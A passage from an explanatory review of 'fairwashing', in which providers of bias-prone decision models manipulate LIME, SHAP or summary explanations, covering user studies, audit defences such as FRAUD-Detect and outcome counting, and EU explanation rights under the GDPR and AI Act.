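Another way to reveal bias is to show it beside each recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole. The researchers assigned each criminal history from the COMPAS data to Black and white men and women alike, so that race and sex did not predict reoffending. Each participant made decisions without help, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the model's racial bias, in an order that varied from person to person.

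The results look encouraging. The racial gap in false positive rates (how often people denied parole to applicants who did not go on to reoffend) averaged 39.6 points without help, 19.8 with AI advice and 17.0 with the chart. Accuracy stayed near 60% in all three cases.

But Daish and colleagues generated the charts with random numbers, so the charts did not describe any model. They showed equal numbers of "high bias" and "low bias" charts, balanced against the advice. They also simulated the AI advice and made it right half the time. If the charts did make people fairer, an invented fairness display can change decisions, and a provider could invent one that makes its model look unbiased.

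The other problem is how the researchers measured the gaps. Participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with AI advice and 32 with the chart. Daish and colleagues took the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, and a gap of that kind is larger on average when it rests on fewer decisions. Among the 8 unaided decisions, only two Black and two white applicants were people who did not reoffend. Suppose a participant ignores race and wrongly denies parole to 40% of such applicants at random. The chance of a 50-point gap between the races is then about 0.499, and the chance of a 100-point gap is about 0.115, so the average gap is

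$$0.499\times 50+0.115\times 100\approx 36 \text{ points}$$

even though this participant has no racial bias at all. The same calculation for the other conditions gives the fourth column below.

| Condition | Decisions | Non-reoffenders of each race | Gap expected by chance | Gap observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 2 | 36 | 39.6 |
| AI advice | 16 | 4 | 27 | 19.8 |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 8 | 19 | 17.0 |

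The racial gap in accuracy matches what chance would produce even more closely. A person who ignored race and was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The observed gaps were 26.6, 16.7 and 11.1.

This calculation is crude because it treats every decision as independent. The balanced advice probably made chance gaps somewhat smaller in the two AI conditions. Daish and colleagues report a simulation, run before the study, in which the variability from unequal numbers was not significant. Still, an unbiased person would show most of the apparent improvement just by making more decisions, so the study gives little reason to think that the chart worked.

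The published averages also suggest that some participants' percentages are based on very few applicants. On average, 45% of the applicants whom participants turned down without help reoffended, compared with 63% when participants had the chart. Half of all applicants reoffended, so a person who is right 60% of the time must be right about more than half of those they turn down. The average can be as low as 45% only because it counts every participant equally, including some who turned down very few applicants.

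The chart made the system harder to use, a finding that does not depend on the gaps. The system's score on a standard usability scale fell from 72.8 with plain AI advice to 65.2 with the chart, and participants correctly identified the size of the displayed bias only 65% of the time.

### Counting outcomes by group

An auditor can skip explanations and compare how a model treats different groups. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard called FairAware to do this and tested it on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard shows how a system that suggests vacancies treats groups defined by age, gender, nationality and other attributes. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they knew which biases were present.

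The dashboard reports four measures for each group:

- how often the system suggests a vacancy to members of the group, compared with the average;
- that rate divided by the rate for the most favoured group;
- how often similar candidates get the same answer;
- how often the answer would change if a candidate's sensitive feature changed.

It combines these into an overall score and lists the three worst-treated groups on its main page.

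When the researchers asked participants to choose an attribute and name the group that fared worst, 42 of 70 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, mostly by naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). If all 14 had the right group in mind, the success rate would be 80% instead of 60%. Only four people named the wrong group.

Participants averaged well under half the marks on a test of how the measures worked, and those with higher scores were no more likely to find the worst-treated group. Human resources employees did no better than job seekers, and years of experience in the field made no difference. Time spent on the task was the strongest predictor of finding that group. People who took longer may have been more careful, so the study doesn't show that forcing everyone to spend more time would help.

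The dashboard makes a gap easy to find because it does the comparison for the reader, but it is much less helpful for finding the cause. One page showed how the attributes related to one another, and only ten participants used it when the researchers asked what else might have influenced a bias. The dashboard therefore leaves the cause of a bias unclear, whereas the bail summary gave a false account of it.

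### Honest and manipulated explanations compared

Few experiments have shown some readers an honest explanation of a model and others a manipulated explanation of the same model. In the bail study, the manipulated summary led readers to the opposite verdict from the honest one. Li and Yin found smaller effects when they replaced LIME and SHAP explanations with manipulated ones, and Kaufman and colleagues' redesigned charts had an even smaller effect.

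These results suggest that a provider benefits most from manipulating an explanation when the honest one would name race or gender. When the honest explanation reveals bias only through a proxy or a misplaced patch on an X-ray, many readers miss the bias anyway, so falsifying the explanation helps the provider less. A lender that trained its model on applicants' colleges instead of their gender could give truthful explanations and expect most applicants to see nothing wrong.

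No study found so far has shown practising professionals LIME or SHAP output from a model rigged to fool those methods. The nearest evidence comes from law students given a false summary and clinicians given unmanipulated heat maps, and neither group did well. The comparison between them is uneven because the law students judged a model while the clinicians diagnosed patients.

Readers were better at noticing bias when the information described it in terms they already understood. Almost all the law students noticed it when they saw rules that mentioned race, including five of the six who could question the model themselves. A chart linking colleges to gender let people recognise that college was a proxy for gender, which explanations alone had not revealed. Group totals let most people find the worst-treated group without understanding the measures. By contrast, accurate facts that left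 out the rule raised trust in the biased bar exam model that Correll and colleagues tested.

Group totals might also have helped the clinicians. A heat map covers only one patient, and a model that diagnoses pneumonia in an 84-year-old may well be right. A table showing that the model rated pneumonia as likely in nearly everyone over 80 but in far fewer people under 80 would have prompted clinicians to ask about age immediately, even if they couldn't read the heat maps.

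## Can manipulated explanations be detected or prevented?

Auditors can catch some manipulated explanations, but each method works against particular tricks and needs data or access that the provider may control. Most clinicians and law students missed hidden bias when they had only an explanation to judge by, so researchers have proposed checks that do not depend on a reader noticing the bias.

| What the auditor does | What the auditor needs | What this can expose |
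|---|---|---|
| Repairs LIME or SHAP | Real records, and permission to query the model | A scaffolded classifier |
| Compares a summary's errors across groups | The model's real decisions and each person's group | A summary that shrinks the gap |
| Counts decisions by group | The model's real decisions and each person's group | Unequal outcomes, whatever the explanation |
| Inspects the model, or insists on a readable one | The model itself | Open use of a sensitive feature |

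### Repairing LIME and SHAP

A scaffolded classifier gives answers that seem unbiased only to inputs that it classifies as artificial, so one defence is to test it with inputs that look real. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the perturbed inputs with records from a data generator, a program that learns how a dataset's features are related and produces new records with similar relationships. The most effective of their three generators grows a forest of random decision trees on the real data. To create a defendant's record, it follows a path down one tree, setting a value for each feature it reaches, then fills in the rest with values typical of the real defendants who ended up at the same point.

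The researchers let the attacker train its detector with the same generators, which makes the test harder and more realistic. LIME with the improved inputs resisted the attack considerably better than ordinary LIME on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. They suspect that the features in that dataset constrain one another too tightly. For example, the racial shares of a community's population have to fit together. A generator that learns such links only roughly might invent a community that is 70% white, 20% Black and 25% Asian, and a detector could learn to spot it.

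With the improved inputs, SHAP resisted manipulation less well than LIME, probably because it still mixes made-up values into a real person's record. IME did not need the improved inputs, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend it for sensitive uses.

The method assumes that the auditor has plenty of trustworthy real records, but the provider usually holds them. Laberge and colleagues showed that a provider can also bias SHAP by choosing which records to hand over. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data.

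Realistic inputs also have a drawback. The fully realistic version of SHAP averages the model's output over people who share the known features, which can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Suppose half of all defendants are Black, half live in the northern district, and 90% of northern defendants are Black. Suppose also that the model uses only race, labeling Black defendants high risk and everyone else low risk. For a Black defendant from the north, learning the district alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so the district gets credit. The table compares this with ordinary SHAP.

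| Model's rule | Ordinary SHAP: race | Ordinary SHAP: district | Realistic inputs: race | Realistic inputs: district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk if Black | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| High risk if from the north | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Ordinary SHAP clearly distinguishes the two models when nobody manipulates the explanations. With realistic inputs, race gets substantial credit in both models, and an auditor would have to tell them apart by the difference between 0.30 and 0.20. More proxies for race make this worse. If nine other features coincided perfectly with race, race would get just a tenth of the credit, even in a model that used only race.

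Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's repaired SHAP uses more realistic inputs, though not fully realistic ones, and its explanations of ordinary models hardly differed from those of standard SHAP. Their repaired LIME gave considerably different explanations from those of standard LIME. So I expect the amount a repair changes explanations of ordinary models to vary with the method, and an auditor can't have both full protection against the scaffold and a sharp distinction between correlated features.

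### Filtering out suspicious answers

Carmichael and Scheirer keep the perturbed inputs and look for answers that seem out of place. Their method needs only the model's final labels and a set of real cases the auditor has collected.

1. The auditor sends the real cases to the model and records the labels.
2. For any new input, the method finds the most similar real cases. It measures how far away the ones with the same label are ($d_{\text{same}}$) and how far away the ones with the other label are ($d_{\text{other}}$).
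3. It gives the input the score $d_{\text{other}}/(d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}})$. A low score means that the model has treated the input unlike its neighbours.
4. It compares the scores of real cases with the scores of LIME's or SHAP's perturbed inputs. If many more of the perturbed inputs have low scores, the model is probably hiding something.

Suppose the model labels a perturbed copy of a defendant's record low risk. Similar real defendants labelled low risk are at a distance of 4 from the copy, and those labelled high risk are at a distance of 1. The copy scores $1/(1+4)=0.2$. To repair an explanation, the auditor discards inputs whose scores would be unusual for real people and draws new ones until there are enough.

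Carmichael and Scheirer tested this method on honest and disguised versions of the biased models that Slack and colleagues had used. The table gives the difference between the scores in step 4, and a higher difference is more suspicious.

| Dataset | LIME, no disguise | LIME, disguise | SHAP, no disguise | SHAP, disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
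| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

The method caught every disguise without a false alarm when the cut-off was between 0 and 0.12 for SHAP and between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. LIME's range is narrow because its copies lie far from real records, where even an undisguised model gives answers that look odd. The researchers found these ranges by looking at both disguised and undisguised models. An auditor with a new dataset and one suspect model would have to choose the cut-off in advance, which seems feasible for SHAP and risky for LIME.

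The filter largely restored the explanations. On COMPAS with two decoys, a score for how well LIME's ranking matched the features the model actually used fell from 0.31 to 0.10 under the disguise and returned to 0.31 with the filter. The filter worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS training records, and its results became stable after about 1,000 perturbed inputs.

Chauhan and colleagues combine LIME and SHAP into a method called SHLIME instead of repairing either one. In their COMPAS tests, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the provider's detector reached an F1 of about 0.75. Beyond that, SHLIME's accuracy declined gradually, while LIME's fell sharply. Real detectors perform much better than that, though. Those Carmichael and Scheirer measured against LIME were right 99% of the time.

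Multiplying the two attributions, as SHLIME does, can also hide a bias that SHAP alone would reveal. Suppose a good detector makes LIME attribute 0.01 to race and 0.6 to the decoy, while SHAP still attributes 0.5 to race and 0.3 to the decoy. The products are 0.005 and 0.18, so SHLIME ranks the decoy first even though SHAP correctly ranked race first. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built a detector specifically for SHLIME, which would be the fair test, or checked how well SHLIME explains ordinary models.

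All these repairs target a model that switches rules when given an artificial input, so they do nothing about a provider that chooses among several valid explanations or writes its own summary.

### Comparing a summary's errors across groups

A summary that understates a model's gap has to get some decisions wrong, and Shamsabadi and colleagues worked out what those errors reveal. For group $g$, let $T_g$ and $F_g$ be the shares of the model's high-risk and low-risk people whom the summary labels high risk. Let $p_0$ be the share of group 0 that the model labels high risk. Then

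$$\text{gap}(E)=(T_1-F_1)\,\text{gap}(B)+(T_0-T_1)\,p_0+(F_0-F_1)(1-p_0)$$

where each gap is the rate for group 0 minus the rate for group 1. The first term is the shrinkage that ordinary inaccuracy causes. The other two terms are zero unless the summary makes errors at different rates in the two groups.

They conclude that a summary with equal error rates across groups understates a biased model's gap unless it matches the model perfectly, so an auditor can't treat every shortfall as fraud. They also state a theorem that nobody can eliminate the shortfall when the model is biased, but their argument shows this only for equal error rates. A summary with 100% fidelity has no shortfall, and errors that differ between the groups can cancel out, which also leaves no shortfall.

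The positive conclusion is that the error rates of each group contain all the information needed to detect the manipulation. Their detector, FRAUD-Detect, calculates the four rates $C_g=[T_g,\,F_g,\,1-F_g,\,1-T_g]$ for each group and measures how far apart the two lists are:

$$C_{KL}=\sum_i C_{0,i}\,\ln\frac{C_{0,i}}{C_{1,i}}$$

The auditor compares the two lists using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when the lists are identical. If it exceeds a chosen cut-off, the auditor concludes that the provider manipulated the summary.

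The model in the earlier example labels 500 of 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants high risk, a gap of 20 percentage points. Each summary below gets 100 people in each group wrong.

| | Honest summary | Flattering summary |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants moved from high to low | 50 | 90 |
| Black defendants moved from low to high | 50 | 10 |
| White defendants moved from high to low | 30 | 10 |
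| White defendants moved from low to high | 70 | 90 |
| High-risk rates in the summary | 50% and 34% | 42% and 38% |
| Gap (points) | 16 | 4 |
| Fidelity in each group | 90% | 90% |
| $C_{KL}$ | 0 | 0.25 |

Overall fidelity is 90% in every group here, so comparing it across groups would show no difference. FRAUD-Detect finds one because it measures the two directions of error separately.

In experiments on COMPAS, Adult Income and a bank marketing dataset, the divergence rose as the researchers made the summaries more flattering. For example, when they halved the gap shown by decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS, the divergence quadrupled.

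A provider that knows about the test can write a summary that stays under the cut-off, so Shamsabadi and colleagues calculated how much it could still hide. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, the provider could pass a cut-off of 0.2 with a summary that showed no gap. When the cut-off was 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points.

The researchers call their detector robust, and it does force an informed provider to reveal part of the gap. But the provider can still hide half of a 21-point gap, which is a useful deception. A lower cut-off would let providers hide less, but it would also wrongly flag more honest ones, since Balagopalan and colleagues found that ordinary summaries are also more accurate for some groups than for others.

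The test can't detect a summary that hides which features the model uses. If postcode is a perfect proxy for race, a summary that uses postcode in place of race makes no errors in either group, so its divergence is zero. Retesting later also does little to catch summaries that understate the gap between groups, because these often fit other models too, as Aïvodji and colleagues found.

An auditor who has the data for FRAUD-Detect already knows the model's real decisions and each person's group, and could calculate the gap between groups directly. The detector is useful because it provides evidence that the provider misled the auditor, which may matter to a court deciding on a penalty.

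### Counting decisions by group

A direct count of the scaffolded classifier's decisions for each group reveals its bias, because it still makes biased decisions about real people. In Carmichael and Scheirer's test against LIME, the disguised COMPAS model agreed with the biased rule on 99% of real defendants, so it labelled almost every Black defendant high risk and almost nobody else.

The version built to fool SHAP sent about 18% of real defendants to the decoy, so about 91% of Black defendants and 9% of others would be labelled high risk. An auditor who sampled ten people from each group would expect to find about nine high-risk labels among the Black defendants and one among the others. If race made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about one in 900 such samples.

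Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who is allowed to query a model should ignore its explanations and calculate fairness measures on an independent dataset. The dataset should consist of real people, because a scaffolded classifier might detect invented ones and make unbiased predictions for them.

Auditors need larger samples to detect smaller biases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 59% and 35%, the high-risk rates in the COMPAS scores, an auditor needs about 64 people per group. For the same chance of detecting a gap of 3 percentage points around a rate of 20%, the auditor needs about 2,800 per group.

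Proxies cause a deeper difficulty, because a gap has many possible causes. Suppose a bail model uses only earlier arrests.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an earlier arrest | 60% | 30% |
| High-risk rate, earlier arrest | 70% | 70% |
| High-risk rate, no earlier arrest | 20% | 20% |
| High-risk rate overall | 50% | 35% |

The overall gap is 15 points, and it disappears when the auditor compares people with the same arrest record. This doesn't show that the model is fair, because a model that used postcode as a stand-in for race would also show no gap among people with the same postcode. Before making such comparisons, someone has to decide which features are legitimate reasons for a difference, and counting can't settle that. Arrests are disputed, since they partly reflect where police patrol.

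Often the auditor doesn't know who belongs to which group, because many lenders and employers never record race. An auditor can guess it from names or addresses, but wrong guesses blur the comparison. If the two groups are the same size and the guess is right for 80% of each, the measured gap is only 60% of the real one, so a gap of 20 points looks like 12. (This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the decisions.)

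The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the EU's AI Act, has made such data easier to use. It lets companies process specially protected personal data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the permission now covers all AI systems, not just those the Act classifies as high-risk, but does not require anyone to look for bias.

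Error-based measures need even more information. To show that COMPAS wrongly flagged more Black than white defendants, ProPublica had to find out who reoffended within two years. Shamsabadi and colleagues chose to compare outcome rates partly because auditors seldom have such information when a dispute begins.

An audit also covers a limited number of cases at one moment. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) proves lower bounds on how unfair a company's model could still be after passing an audit of fixed size. Larger audits lower these bounds but don't generally remove them, and experiments with models for student performance, credit and reoffending showed the same trend. The bounds describe the worst case, where a company has unlimited freedom to change its model, and the models in the experiments allowed less freedom. Real decisions therefore need continued checking after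 a model is approved.

A second source of information can also help auditors detect manipulation. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) compares a platform's answers to its auditor with another record of its behaviour, which may contain mistakes. In one test, an auditor with a single source wrongly judged the platform fair once it had manipulated about a third of its answers. Contradictions between the two sources increased steadily with the manipulation, so they would eventually have exposed it.

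### Are explanations worth repairing?

Bordt and colleagues doubt that better explanation methods can settle a dispute between opposed parties, mainly because a complicated model has no single true explanation that an auditor could check the provider's against. For a common kind of model on the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On a breast cancer dataset, they could hardly tell the SHAP explanations of a 96% accurate classifier from those of one trained on random labels.

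They also question the comparison with human experts. People learn to trust a doctor whose explanations hold up over many visits, and the doctor has a reason to be truthful because a false explanation would damage that trust. But an applicant refused by a bank usually gets one explanation and may never deal with the bank again.

The researchers who repair LIME and SHAP see more value in them. Carmichael and Scheirer regard both methods as suited to an auditor who can only send cases to a model and read the answers. Bordt and colleagues reply, in effect, that such an auditor could test the model directly.

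The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests might resemble explanation algorithms, and insist only that the examiner design and run them. SHAP meets that condition when an auditor runs it with the auditor's own reference cases, but not when the bank supplies the same chart. The two sides still disagree about whether the auditor's chart has a right answer. It plainly does for a rule that uses only race, but for a model that mixes forty correlated features, the result depends on choices that the provider can contest.

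Direct tests of outcomes can also miss unfair reasoning. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard point out that a model can produce equal outcomes and still reason differently about different groups. For example, it might approve two loan applicants with identical finances but penalise one more heavily for debt because of group membership, which a count of approvals would miss. However, they conclude that post hoc methods cannot certify fair reasoning either, at least without causal assumptions.

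### Opening the model

An inspector who sees the code and training data has the best chance of finding deliberate manipulation. A scaffolded classifier would be easy to spot because its code contains a detector and a second model that has no business purpose. The inspector can also confirm that the provider ran its explanation method with sensible settings.

Code inspection is much less effective against subtler choices, such as picking whichever accurate model has the most flattering explanations, because that model's code looks ordinary. Bordt and colleagues add that inspecting a system built by a large team takes considerable staff and money, and may be impossible in practice even when the provider hides nothing.

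Companies often refuse inspection to protect trade secrets, a problem that cryptography can partly solve. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model without revealing it. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed model produced the answer and reveals nothing else. An auditor can then be sure that customers' decisions come from the model it approved. If the law also required a proof for the explanation, this would stop Le Merrer and Trédan's dishonest lender, who explains a different model from the one that made the decision.

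But the proof shows only that a particular program ran. A scaffolded classifier, including its detector, is one fixed program, so it would pass. The auditor still has to test what the model does, and the commitment ensures that the test results stay valid. Producing such proofs also takes far more computation than running the model, which is easier to accept for a short credit formula than for a large neural network.

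The simplest protection is to use a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules, so that no separate explanation exists to manipulate. If a bank publishes its lending rules, applicants can check them against their own records. If the rules predict approval and the bank refused, it did not follow them. Applicants can't prove this from a simplified summary of a complex model, because the bank can always call a mismatch an ordinary error of simplification.

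Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja cite legal research which found that bias is hard to detect and prevent even in a completely transparent model, because other features correlate with the sensitive one and can act as proxies for it. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to resist manipulation better than post hoc explanations do, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this against a hostile provider. They warn that banning black boxes could hold back useful applications, but think a society unwilling to give the provider any discretion has no other option.

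### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues described the extent of this right as unsettled. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, clarified the right on 27 February 2025 in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

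A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of a credit reference agency's automated assessment, although her credit score was good according to Recent developments in European Consumer Law's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not explaining the assessment, or at least not explaining adequately why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

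The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, gives the main points:

- The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.
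- A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

A summary that replaces race with missed court dates does not describe the procedure that the provider "actually applied", so it would seem to breach the duty even with 98% fidelity. The official heading of the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) also lists verification of the accuracy of the information among its subjects.

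The ruling offers less protection against explanations that are true but selective. A counterfactual explanation states how different data would have changed the result, and a lender can choose a true one that leaves out gender. The procedure for trade secrets is probably the stronger protection, since it gives the disputed information to someone with the power to examine it.

These rights apply to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court has read that condition broadly. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

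Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a second right. It covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system on the Act's list, which includes systems for employment, education, access to essential services and the administration of justice. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that the right also applies when a person made the final decision with the system's help. It would therefore cover a decision by a judge who consults a risk score, which the GDPR right might not.

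The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act shortly before that date, but for high-risk systems it postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. In *Digital Omnibus AI*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns companies against assuming a general extension. On this reading, the right to an explanation already applies.

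Article 86's practical effect before late 2027 is less certain. The postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now apply to the systems on the list from 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 doesn't cover any. The same sections contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems, so regulators will also have less documentation to check explanations against.

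Neither law prescribes an explanation method or requires a company to prove that its explanation matches its model. An applicant who receives a false but plausible explanation would have to suspect that it was false before any authority investigated.

### Documented cases

The studies of these attacks and defences include no proven case of a company manipulating LIME, SHAP or a summary model to hide bias. Slack and colleagues, Aïvodji and colleagues, and Shamsabadi and colleagues all describe hypothetical providers. Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to explain its assessment, but the Austrian court did not find that it had given a false explanation. Facebook's incomplete advert explanations, which Le Merrer and Trédan mention, come closer, but an incomplete explanation doesn't establish intent to deceive.

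The lack of a proven case in this research is weak evidence that manipulation is rare. A successful deception would look like an ordinary explanation, and few outsiders have had the data to check one. Similarly, Volkswagen's cars passed official emissions tests for years before independent researchers measured their exhaust on the road.
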